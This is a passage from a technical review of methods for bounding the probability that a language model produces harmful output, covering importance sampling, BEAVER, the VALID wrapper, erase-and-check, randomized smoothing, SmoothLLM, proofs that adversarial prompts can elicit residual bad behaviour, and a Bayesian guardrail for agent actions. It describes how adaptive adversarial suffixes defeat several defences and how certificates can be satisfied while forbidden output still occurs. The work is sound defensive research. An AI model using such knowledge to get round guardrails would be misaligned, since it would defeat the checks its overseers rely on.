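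Drawing more samples would help, but we don't know how many to draw. According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), the required number depends on $1 + \chi^2(P_H \,\|\, Q)$, which is about 64 here. (Getting the chance of missing A below 5% takes 299 draws.) This divergence, like the gap in the ELBO, depends on the unknown $P_H$.

The samples may not show that the estimate is wrong. A common check is to estimate the variance of the result from the same draws and stop when it is small. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that this check is likely to pass by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however badly the proposal fits. In the example, 50 draws of B all have the same weight, so the estimated variance is zero even though the estimate is wrong.

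### An upper bound for diffusion models

For masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in varying orders, an upper bound is needed even for the probability of a single text, because the standard ELBO gives only a lower bound. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad et al., 2025) derives an upper bound using the Rényi inequality.

They built the bound for training. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of texts that earn good rewards and lowers the probability of texts that earn bad ones. Raising the ELBO of a good text works, because the text's probability can't be lower than its floor. Lowering the ELBO of a bad text guarantees nothing, because the probability can stay where it was while the floor drops. SPG therefore lowers an upper bound instead. For a text $y$ of $L$ tokens and any $\beta \ge 1$, the bound has the form

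$$\log P(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_i \mid \text{visible tokens})^{\beta}\big] + C$$

where the average runs over random patterns of blanks that include position $i$. The constant $C$ is zero if $\beta$ is at least $L$. For smaller $\beta$ it depends on the number of steps in the blanking process but not on the model, so training can ignore it.

An upper bound must include the constant $C$. If the process has $S$ steps, $C$ is by definition at least $(L^2/\beta)\log S$. For 256 tokens, 128 steps and $\beta = 2$, that is more than 150,000. Since a log-probability cannot exceed 0, the theorem is true in this case but gives no useful bound. Wang and colleagues chose $\beta$ from 1, 1.5 and 2 and trained with responses of 256 tokens, so in practice they use the formula without the constant.

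Without the constant, the formula can fall below the true probability even when computed exactly. The earlier two-token text has probability 0.05 in a random order. Suppose its first token has probability 0.4 if the model fills it in first and 0.2 if second, while its second token has probability 0.1 if first and 0.2 if second. With $\beta = 1$ and no constant, the formula gives $0.3 \times 0.15 = 0.045$, which is too low. With $\beta = 2$, which is large enough for two tokens, the formula can never fall below the true probability, and in this example it happens to equal it, giving $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.025} = 0.05$.

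Sampling adds the downward bias described above, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the logarithm is again outside the average. They tried a looser version that samples can estimate without bias, but it trained worse. Their best results came from averaging the upper bound with the ELBO. On Sudoku puzzles, mean accuracy was 90.0% with this mixture, 86.1% with the upper bound and 82.4% with the ELBO. A mixture of an upper and a lower bound is not itself a bound, but this does no harm in training.

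The experiments in *SPG* cover mathematics, logic puzzles and code, and do not measure harmful output. Like the ELBO, the theorem assumes that the model fills in blanks in random order, which the leading open models do not do. It also bounds the probability of only one text, while the probability of harm is a sum over every harmful text. The version with $\beta \ge L$ could still supply the upper bound on $\log Q(y)$ needed for a lower bound when the proposal is a diffusion model that fills in blanks in random order.

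### A proved limit on the importance weights

The toy estimate failed because an output that the draws missed had a large weight. A proof that no harmful output has a weight above some number $M$ would repair it, because then

$$p = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[w(y)\,h(y)\big] \;\le\; M \times Q(\text{harmful})$$

and sampling from the proposal can put an upper limit on $Q(\text{harmful})$, the share of its outputs that are harmful.

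A simple way to limit the weights is to take half the draws from the target model and half from a model that readily produces harmful answers. The combined proposal then gives every output at least half its probability under the target model, so no weight exceeds 2. But this gains nothing over ordinary sampling. An output that the combined proposal produces with probability $3/N$ has about a 5% chance of not appearing in $N$ draws, and its probability under the target model may be as high as $6/N$. Establishing an upper bound of one in a million therefore still takes millions of draws.

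A more useful limit requires knowledge about the outputs nobody has sampled. This can come from the system's design, if it keeps each output's probability within a fixed multiple of its probability under a trusted model. It can also come from an assumption about the shape of the harmful set. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) takes this second approach for simulated failures of safety-critical systems. It shows that two standard rare-event methods can underestimate the failure probability without any warning sign. Its own certified upper bound assumes "orthogonal monotonicity", which means roughly that if some combination of input values causes a failure, so does every combination in which all the values are at least as large. This is reasonable for some physical systems, but text has no such ordering, because an extra sentence can make a harmless answer harmful or turn apparent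 instructions into a warning against following them.

### Ceilings from exact harmful samples

Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, found another way to reverse the direction of a bound, using an exact sample from the distribution. Such a sample provides information about the part of the distribution that a search might have missed.

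Suppose, then, that somebody can draw outputs exactly from $P_H$, so that each harmful output turns up in the same proportion as among the target model's own harmful outputs. Averaging the reciprocals of their importance weights gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_H}\left[\frac{1}{w(y)}\right] = \sum_{y\ \text{harmful}} \frac{P(y)}{p}\cdot\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} = \frac{Q(\text{harmful})}{p} \;\le\; \frac{1}{p}$$

By Markov's inequality, the sample mean $\hat r$ of these reciprocals exceeds $20/p$ in at most 5% of repetitions. So $p \le 20/\hat r$ with 95% confidence for any proposal distribution. This is a certified upper bound, and it corresponds to the rule that one twentieth of the mean weight is a lower bound on $p$.

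With $m$ independent exact samples, the factor of 20 shrinks to $20^{1/m}$, and the bound at the same confidence is $p \le 20^{1/m}/r_{\min}$, where $r_{\min}$ is the smallest reciprocal weight. In the toy model with the 80/20 proposal, every reciprocal weight is 200, so one exact sample gives a ceiling of 0.1 and ten give 0.0067, close to the true 0.005. The method also remains valid with the hidden third output, which has probability 0.3. That output would make up 98% of the exact samples, and its reciprocal weight would be zero. Drawing it even once would make $r_{\min}$ zero, so the calculation would give no useful ceiling.

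The samples have to be exact. Grosse and colleagues warn that the result can be too low if the samples are approximate and the sampler has missed an important region. Harmful outputs collected by a search, a red team or a fine-tuned model are approximate samples, because nobody knows what they leave out.

#### The toxic-story experiment

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied the idea to language models. Sequential Monte Carlo writes $K$ texts side by side. After each new token, the program:

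1. weights every unfinished text by how promising it looks;
2. draws $K$ texts at random in proportion to those weights, so that promising ones multiply and others disappear;
3. extends each survivor by another token.

The "twist" is a learned function that predicts whether an unfinished text will end up with the target property. The product of the average weights from all the steps is an unbiased estimate of $p$, even if the twist predicts poorly.

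The lower bound is the average logarithm of this estimate over the sampler's own runs. For the upper bound, the program plants one exact harmful text among the $K$ and keeps it through every round of selection. The average logarithm over these modified runs is at least $\log p$. With $K = 1$ and the even-split proposal, the toy model gives a lower bound of 0.004 and an upper bound of 0.0061, and both converge to $p$ as $K$ grows.

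Zhao and colleagues tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. A story counted as toxic only if a toxicity classifier gave it a probability above 99%. Plain importance sampling from the unmodified model generally drew no toxic stories at all, so its lower bound failed. Adding the selection steps eventually brought the two bounds together. When the learned twist also guided the choice of each token, the bounds met with a $K$ orders of magnitude smaller.

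So the method can bound a small harm probability from above and below, but the upper bound needs an exact toxic story, which is hard to get. Zhao and colleagues used rejection sampling, generating ordinary stories until the classifier flagged one, and this could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Anyone who has made those draws can already get an upper bound by counting. One toxic story in 200,000 independent draws gives an upper bound of about $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$ with 95% confidence, with no proposal, weights or twist. The bidirectional bounds can make the estimate more precise, but they don't avoid the need for so many draws. The paper mainly uses them to measure how closely a sampler matches its target distribution, which is a good use for them.

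For some tasks, exact samples take no extra computation. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues wanted openings that lead to a given ending. They let the model write 25 tokens and treated the last 10 as the given ending, which makes the first 15 an exact sample of the openings that precede it. This works because the ending can be whatever the model happened to write. When the condition is harm, it is fixed in advance, so sampling has to continue until an output meets it.

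### Counting the safe outputs

The remaining repair avoids sampling. If a search lists harmless answers with a total probability of 0.99, the total probability of harmful answers is certain to be at most 0.01. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an algorithm that computes upper and lower bounds on a model's behaviour on one prompt.

BEAVER grows a tree of openings, as the tree search of Nazeri and colleagues does, but it keeps every branch. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved text. If the text is unfinished, one pass through the model gives the probabilities of all its continuations, which join the tree. If it is a complete answer, the judge labels it. All the probability therefore belongs to one of three totals, for harmless answers, harmful answers and unresolved texts, and these always add up to 1:

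$$\text{harmful total} \;\le\; p \;\le\; 1 - \text{harmless total}$$

Both bounds are valid no matter when the search stops, and they differ by the unresolved total. The judge can be any deterministic rule or classifier applied to the finished answer.

The main results, however, concern lower bounds on the probability of harm. On tests of privacy leaks, insecure code and toxicity with five open models, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. Wadhwa and colleagues also certify, with 95% confidence, that for every task and model at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their test distribution are risky. A "risky" verdict means that the probability of a harmful answer provably exceeds a threshold. A "safe" verdict requires the search to find enough probability on harmless answers.

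Certifying an upper bound means enumerating harmless answers, which is much harder than enumerating harmful ones. A search can stop at a harmful opening if later text cannot undo the harm, but it has to follow a harmless answer to its end. The harmless probability is also spread over many answers. To certify a ceiling of 1%, the search must find harmless answers whose probabilities add up to at least 99%. If the answers are 100 tokens long and every token has probability 0.9, that takes about 37,000 answers. If every token has probability 0.5, it takes about $10^{30}$.

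BEAVER's stopping rule does not avoid this problem. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that their search order is the most efficient possible for resolving every text above a chosen probability, which they call the tolerance. But the tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved text, not their total probability. If a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 100 steps, a search to a tolerance of one in a million ends after about a million passes, when every opening is 20 tokens long. Each opening then has a probability below one in a million, but together they hold all of the probability, so the upper bound on the probability of harm is still 1.

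Counting works best when a model's answers are short or nearly always the same. If a model gives the same refusal to a dangerous request 97% of the time, following that refusal to its end takes one pass per token and proves an upper bound of 3% on the probability of a hazardous answer to that prompt. Proving a bound of 0.01% would require the search to account for almost all of the remaining 3%, which is spread across many different answers that are each improbable.

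## Upper bounds built into the system

A proved limit on how far a model's output probabilities can rise above a trusted model's would cap the probability of harmful outputs, including ones nobody has sampled. Ordinary language models have no such limit, but developers can impose one by wrapping the model in a procedure that withholds some of its answers. They can also put a certified filter in front of the model. These bounds apply to the altered system, not to the model alone. They can cover every prompt in a stated set, including prompts chosen by an attacker, whereas random sampling of prompts can certify only an average over a distribution.

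### How VALID caps the probability of an answer

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, built a wrapper called VALID for chatbots that should stay on one subject, such as health advice. It combines a capable main model $L$, which sees the user's prompt $x$, with a small guide model $G$, which its developers train from scratch on permitted text only. The guide assigns a probability to an answer without seeing the prompt. For each prompt, the system does the following:

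1. It samples an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens from the main model.
2. It computes the answer's probability under both models, $L(y \mid x)$ and $G(y)$.
3. If the ratio $L(y \mid x)/G(y)$ is at most $2^{kN}$, it returns the answer.
4. Otherwise it discards the answer and tries again. After $T$ failed attempts it declines to respond.

The developer chooses the threshold $k$. With $k = 3$, the main model's probability may exceed the guide's by a factor of 8 per token on average. If $M(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the whole system returns $y$, then for every prompt $x$

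$$M(y \mid x) \;\le\; 2^{kN} \times T \times G(y)$$

The bound holds because the system can return $y$ on a given attempt only if it samples $y$, which happens with probability $L(y \mid x)$, and $y$ passes the test for this prompt. If $y$ passes, $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, so each attempt adds at most that much to the probability of returning $y$. There are at most $T$ attempts, so the total is at most $T \cdot 2^{kN} G(y)$. This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so no prompt can raise it.

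A prompt that makes the main model almost certain to write a forbidden text also makes the ratio too large, so the test blocks the answer. An attacker therefore needs a prompt that makes the text likely, but not so likely that it fails the test, and usually has to find it without seeing the guide's probabilities. Even the best such prompt cannot raise the probability that the system outputs the text above the cap. The proof holds however good or bad the guide is. If the guide gives a forbidden text a high probability, the cap for that text is loose but still valid.

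### What VALID achieved and what it cost

Emde and colleagues tested the wrapper on three subjects:

| Permitted subject | Main model | Size of the guide | Forbidden test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, Bible text and other prose |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | The same, plus newsgroup posts on other subjects |
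| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Questions and answers on non-medical subjects |

For each subject, they set $k$ so that the test rejected 10% of permitted texts. At that setting, 95% of the forbidden texts had a cap below $10^{-10}$. In the medical system, the cap on the median forbidden text was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that the unguarded main model produced the same text after an ordinary prompt. An attacker's prompt could raise the unguarded probability, so the comparison understates the improvement.

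Tighter caps make the wrapper refuse more permitted answers. To cap every forbidden test text in the medical system at $10^{-5}$ with a single attempt per prompt, the wrapper had to reject about 15% of permitted answers. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research, the score fell from 73.4% without the wrapper to 66.7% with a cap of $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% with a cap of $10^{-10}$. A question counted as correct only if the main model picked the right option and the wrapper accepted the benchmark's written answer. The drop in score therefore measures refusals of the benchmark's answers, and the model's own answers might be refused at a different rate. Allowing more attempts recovers some permitted answers and raises the cap only in proportion to the number of attempts, $T$.

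The bound is possible because the guide does not use the prompt, but this also lets some bad answers through. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about filing tax returns, but if a tax chatbot gave the same answer to a question about how often to shower, the guide would accept it. Emde and colleagues also expect a small guide to miss the difference between a sentence and its opposite. VALID can therefore keep a medical chatbot away from other subjects, but it is a poor defence against dangerous medical advice. Blocking such advice would require judging its consequences, which Bayesian guardrails attempt to do.

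### From one output to a set of outputs

The probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful outputs, but VALID caps the probability of each output separately. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the caps is intractable, because there are too many forbidden texts and nobody can describe the set exactly. They instead define a "domain certificate" as the largest cap on any forbidden text. In practice they compute this maximum over a finite test set, so it doesn't cover other forbidden texts.

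The sum is easy to write down, even if nobody can calculate it. Let $F_N$ be the set of forbidden outputs of $N$ tokens, and let $G(F_N)$ be the guide's total probability for the set. Adding up the inequality gives

$$M(F_N \mid x) \;\le\; 2^{kN} \times T \times G(F_N)$$

A probability is never more than 1, so the bound is informative only if $G(F_N)$, the guide's total probability for all forbidden texts of $N$ tokens, is below $2^{-kN}/T$. For $k = 3$, $N = 100$ and $T = 4$, the total has to be below $1.2 \times 10^{-91}$. The setting that best separated permitted from forbidden texts in the medical experiment was $k = 5.35$, which requires a total below about $10^{-161}$ for 100 tokens and one attempt.

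Sampling could not confirm a number that small, and it is probably too low. If a forbidden opening makes the whole text forbidden, as in the tree search of Nazeri and colleagues, one ten-token opening is enough to break the limit. Even if the guide gives each of those tokens a probability of only 0.01, its total probability for the forbidden set is at least $10^{-20}$, about 70 orders of magnitude too high.

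A system can even satisfy the certificate while producing forbidden text every time. Suppose that at each of 100 positions the guide gives probability 0.1 to each of two tokens, and that every text made from these choices is forbidden. There are $2^{100}$ such texts, or about $10^{30}$. Each has probability $10^{-100}$ under the guide, so with $k = 3$ and $T = 4$ each has a cap of $8 \times 10^{-10}$. Suppose also that some prompt makes the main model write only these texts, choosing evenly between the two tokens at every position. The main model then gives each text probability $2^{-100}$, which exceeds the guide's by a factor of 5 per token. The test allows a factor of 8 per token, so the wrapper accepts the first answer it samples. The output is therefore forbidden with probability 1, even though the probability of each individual text is far below its cap.

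Real models don't behave so neatly, and in the experiments the test rejected most forbidden texts, including 99% of those in the medical set-up at $k = 5.35$. But that detection rate was measured on test texts and is not part of the certificate.

The same gap affects the practical reading that Emde and colleagues suggest. They recommend a certificate of about $10^{-9}$ for a service that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one response a year from a set of forbidden test responses. Such a service answers about 315 million requests a year, so with a cap of $10^{-9}$, any one forbidden text should appear at most 0.32 times a year on average. The reading is therefore correct for a single text. For a list of 1,000 texts, however, the same cap allows up to 315 appearances a year, and for the whole forbidden set it allows a forbidden text in every response, as in the example above.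 To keep a set to one appearance a year, its caps must add up to no more than about $3 \times 10^{-9}$.

A deployer with a short list of exact texts could do this addition. VALID grew out of copyright research, where the concern is often the copying of a particular work. A cap on each text suits that concern but is a poor fit for hazardous instructions, which work just as well when reworded.

A bound on the whole forbidden set $F$ would be possible if the permitted ratio did not grow with length. If the system accepts an answer only when $L(y \mid x)/G(y)$ is at most a fixed number $K$, and the guide is the proposal distribution, then no importance weight exceeds $K \times T$. The probability of forbidden output is therefore at most $K \times T \times G(F)$. If 300,000 draws from the guide contain no forbidden text, $G(F)$ is at most $10^{-5}$ with 95% confidence. With $K = 100$ and one attempt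 ($T = 1$), the upper bound is then 0.001 for every possible prompt.

A fixed threshold makes the system less useful. Emde and colleagues let the threshold grow with length because the ratio grows with length for permitted answers too. In their illustration, the main model gives each token of a permitted answer twice the guide's probability, so the ratio for 100 tokens is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. To keep that ratio within 100, the main model could exceed the guide's probability by less than 5% per token. Its answers would then be hardly better than the guide's, and Emde and colleagues found that a guide alone performs much worse than the full system. A fixed threshold is more promising for very short answers, since doubling the guide's probability on each of six tokens gives a ratio of only 64.

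### Erase-and-check

Filtering prompts avoids the sum over outputs, because a blocked prompt gets no answer in any wording. The hard part is then dealing with the set of possible prompts. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method of this kind, erase-and-check, to defend against attackers who disguise a harmful request by adding tokens.

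The method starts with an ordinary safety filter that labels a prompt harmful or safe. To defend against attacks that add tokens to the end of a prompt, it removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit $d$. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has appended at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, the method is certain to block the extended version, whichever tokens the attacker chose.

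The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on undisguised requests, and measuring it requires no attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard benchmark, so at most 8% of those requests could get through with any added ending within the limit. A small classifier, DistilBERT, detected all 120 test requests after Kumar and colleagues had trained and tuned it on the other 400 requests in the benchmark. With no misses in 120, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate for requests of the same kind is still about 2.5%.

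The same argument works when the attacker inserts a block of tokens anywhere or scatters them through the prompt, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a prompt that arrives with 20 tokens, and a limit of six erased tokens, the counts are:

| What the attacker adds | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 tokens at the end | 7 |
| A block of up to 6 tokens anywhere | 106 |
| Up to 6 tokens scattered anywhere | 60,460 |

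In the experiments with DistilBERT, checking a prompt took about 0.3 seconds for a block of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens. Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. For endings of up to 20 tokens, the system labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

The guarantee covers only added tokens. Rewording or translating the request creates a new harmful prompt, which the system is certain to block only if the filter recognises it as harmful.

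### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives bounds that hold against attackers who replace tokens. Suppose a detector scores prompts from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The smoothed detector scores many randomly altered copies of the prompt and averages the results. It blocks the prompt if the average reaches a threshold $\tau$. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculate how far an attacker can lower that average by replacing $d$ tokens.

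The calculation is simplest when each alteration hides every token independently with probability $\beta$. The original prompt and the attacked one differ in $d$ positions. With probability $\beta^d$ the alteration hides all $d$ of them, and the two prompts then look identical to the detector. In every other case, the worst possible detector would score the attacked prompt 0. If the original prompt's average score is $p_A$, the attacked prompt's average is therefore at least

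$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

The same reasoning applies when the alterations replace tokens with random ones instead of hiding them, but the calculation has to sort the altered texts by how many times likelier they are to come from the attacked prompt than from the original. Chen and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem. To find the worst case, they assign the known total $p_A$ to the texts with the lowest ratios first. They prove that this gives the best possible bound from $p_A$ alone.

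In their main experiment, $\beta$ was 0.1 and the threshold $\tau$ was $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$. With hidden tokens, the formula then requires these scores on the original prompt:

| Tokens replaced | Chance that all are hidden | Average score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90005 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.99005 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.99905 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.99995 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | impossible |

On 50 AdvBench requests, the certificate for a detector based on GPT-4o covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens with random replacement and 2.00 with hiding. For Vicuna-7B, a weaker model, it covered about one. Each certificate required a million altered copies of the request. The 99% confidence level applies to each request separately, not to all 50 at once.

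A certificate covering much more than two tokens would make the detector flag harmless prompts, because replacing about three tokens is on average enough to remove the harmful meaning from these short requests, according to the paper's annotations. The low threshold is a more serious limitation. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 0.1 for six representative cases, the average number of covered tokens fell to zero. At that threshold, the formula requires an average score of exactly 1 to cover even one hidden token, and no finite sample can confirm such a score.

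A low threshold also requires many detector runs. If the detector gives yes/no answers and an attacked prompt's average is just at $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, the system needs about 100,000 runs to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one "yes". Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by calibrating on harmless prompts, and note that this is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

They also tested a version meant for attacks that append a string. It adds padding to the end of the request and alters only the tokens after the first ten, with $\beta = 0.25$. With random replacement, the certificate for a detector based on Llama 3 8B covered an average of 6.41 replaced tokens, whereas the attacks in the same paper append 20 tokens. The certificate also counts replacements inside the padded region, so it does not cover an appended string of arbitrary length, and it does not cover inserted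 or deleted tokens.

The attacks in the paper show why a proof is useful even when it covers so little. Chen and colleagues tested four non-randomized defences, including a filter for unnatural text and a reminder to behave safely. When the attacker prepared the added string against an undefended Llama 3 8B, the defended model still refused 98% to 100% of the requests. When the attacker optimised the string against the complete defended system, the model refused none. Randomized defences held up better, with refusal rates of 62% to 88% across three models. But a failed attack doesn't show that other attacks would fail, and Chen and colleagues think the randomness hindered their search more than it protected the models. They also note that twenty freely chosen tokens are enough to make a detector classify a harmful request as harmless.

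### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies random changes to the prompt of the target model itself. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, changes a percentage of the characters in each, and collects the model's answers. It then takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority. The idea came from the observation that changing 10% of the characters in a machine-optimised attack string could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

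The certificate assumes that the attack is what Robey and colleagues call "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once at least $k$ characters of the added string have changed. The chance that one altered copy is harmless is then the chance that the random changes affect at least $k$ of those characters, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each outcome of the vote.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that it fails. The success rate falls off gradually as more characters change. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve was

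$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

which levels off at 1.3% and never reaches zero. They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, "(k, ε)-unstable": once at least $k$ characters of the string have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that a single altered copy is harmless is then at least $1 - \varepsilon$ times the chance of $k$ or more hits.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, an organisation wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The curve drops below 0.05 at $k = 6$. If 24 characters are changed at random in a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string, at least six of the changes fall in the attack string with probability 0.978. Each copy is therefore harmless with probability at least $0.95 \times 0.978 = 0.93$. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say ten copies are typically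 enough. The formula gives a success rate above 99.99% for ten copies and above 95% for two.

That improvement from voting requires $\varepsilon$ to hold for each attack string separately, but the fitted curve is an average over many strings. Suppose 5% of strings survive every change and the other 95% never survive six or more changes. The average is still 5%, but each string now succeeds on either all copies of a prompt or none, so the defence fails against 5% of the strings however many copies it uses.

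The value of $\varepsilon$ is also specific to one attack on one model. Kumarappan and Mehrotra report that PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request in natural language, would need a higher $k$, and they assume that the attacker cannot adapt to the random changes. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an attacker who optimised against the complete system got Llama 2 with SmoothLLM to answer 32% of requests without a refusal. The two experiments may have used different settings, and checking for refusal phrases is a crude test that counts confused or harmless answers as successes. Still, 32% is far above 5%, which suggests that a value of $\varepsilon$ fitted to one attack does not bound the failure rate under another. The defence requires one run of the model per copy and modestly reduces quality on ordinary prompts.

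### Can a prompt bring out any behaviour that remains?

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Avnery and colleagues argue that training that makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it cannot protect a model against adversarial prompts. Within their framework, they prove that if the behaviour has any non-zero probability, some prompt brings it out, and that longer prompts do so more reliably.

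They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ with a small weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$ with the remaining weight:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

A prompt $s$ changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. The odds of the ill-behaved component become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

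If the prompt consists of sentences that are more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of $P_-$. Suppose that each sentence adds 1 to the natural logarithm of these odds and that $\alpha$ is one in a million. After 14 sentences the two components have roughly equal weight, and after 19 the ill-behaved one has more than 99%. If safety training made $\alpha$ another million times smaller, the attacker would need only 14 more sentences.

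The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The ill-behaved component has a negative average score $\gamma$, on a scale from −1 to 1 that rates every sentence for the behaviour.
- The two components stay distinguishable. However long the text already is, the next sentence from $P_-$ raises the logarithm of the ratio by more than a fixed amount $\beta$ on average.
- The model responds to a prompt exactly as the mixture would, by reweighting its components.
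- The attacker can write a prompt as long as the argument requires.

Assuming a mixture is a weak assumption on its own, because any distribution can be split into two parts. The second condition is more demanding, because a model might stop treating further bad sentences as new evidence. Wolf and colleagues measured possible values of $\beta$ on models from the LLaMA family, and used prompts built by their method to make such models misbehave. They also extend the result to models with a protective opening prompt and to conversations in which the attacker can write only a little at each turn, but this requires a further condition on how much the evidence varies from sentence to sentence.

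VALID's bound covers every prompt, including these, and the two results are compatible. Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to the main model inside the wrapper, and an attacker may well be able to make that model write forbidden text. The complete system compares each answer with a guide that the prompt cannot influence, so it does not respond by reweighting a mixture. Wolf and colleagues also prove that picking the best of $n$ answers gives no protection, but such a system has to return one of them even when all $n$ are bad, while VALID can decline to answer.

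The results also concern different quantities. Wolf and colleagues show that a kind of behaviour can become likely, whatever words express it, while VALID limits the probability of each exact text. In the example with $2^{100}$ forbidden texts, a prompt makes forbidden output certain even though no single output has a probability above $10^{-30}$. The input filters avoid a conflict for a different reason, which is that their certificates cover only small attacks. The certificates covered up to 20 added tokens or two replaced ones, far less than a prompt with 19 added sentences.

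## Bayesian bounds on the harm of an action

VALID and the input filters work on text and do not predict what happens after the system answers. An AI agent takes actions, such as running commands or placing orders, and the harm they cause often depends on facts that nobody knows for certain. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that computes an upper bound on the probability of harm from each proposed action and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a limit. The bound applies to one action in one situation, so nobody has to test every possible input in advance.

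### Why the true theory rarely loses its weight

The guardrail starts with a finite or countably infinite list of theories. Each theory assigns probabilities to everything the system might observe and to the harm that each action might cause. Each theory $i$ has a prior weight $P(i)$, and the weights sum to 1. After the system observes data $D$, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the theory assigned to $D$, then rescales the results to sum to 1, giving the posterior weights $P(i \mid D)$. The central assumption is that one theory on the list, $i^*$, is true, although nobody knows which.

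An unlucky run of data can make the true theory look implausible, but there is a limit to how often this happens. Let $W$ be 1 divided by the true theory's current weight, and let $P_i(z)$ be the probability that theory $i$ gives to the next observation $z$. Since $z$ comes from the true theory, the average of the next $W$ is

$$\sum_z P_{i^*}(z)\,\frac{\sum_i P(i \mid D)\,P_i(z)}{P(i^* \mid D)\,P_{i^*}(z)} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_i P(i \mid D)}{P(i^* \mid D)} = \frac{1}{P(i^* \mid D)}$$

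So $W$ never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that such a price ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, because otherwise buying the share and selling it when it reached that price would make a profit on average. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight.

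### The bound

To compute the bound, rank the theories by posterior weight and choose a cut-off $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Keep a theory if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let $I_\alpha$ be the set of theories kept. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every action $x$,

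$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, i^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, i, D)$$

The bound holds because the highest prediction in a set that contains the true theory is at least as high as the true theory's own prediction. The true theory's weight stays above $\alpha$, which keeps it in the set, unless the data are so misleading that the weight falls below $\delta P(i^*)$.

The confidence term $\delta$ is the chance that the data ever cause the guardrail's bound to fail. It covers all times and all actions together, so the guarantee is no weaker when an agent searches thousands of actions for one that passes. It is separate from the risk of the action, so an action with a correct bound of 5% may still cause harm one time in twenty. For a given cut-off $\alpha$, the chance that the bound ever fails is at most $\alpha / P(i^*)$.

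### An example with three theories

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder of old files, and harm means losing data that somebody needs. A quiet week is one in which no program opens the files.

| Theory | Prior weight | Chance of a quiet week | Chance that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the files | 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 |
| A program still reads them | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| They are the only backup | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

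After two quiet weeks, the posterior weights are 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. If the guardrail blocks actions with a bound above 10%, its decision depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Bound on harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Unused | 0.001 | Allow |
| 0.1 | Unused, still read | 0.05 | Allow |
| 0.01 | All three | 0.9 | Block |

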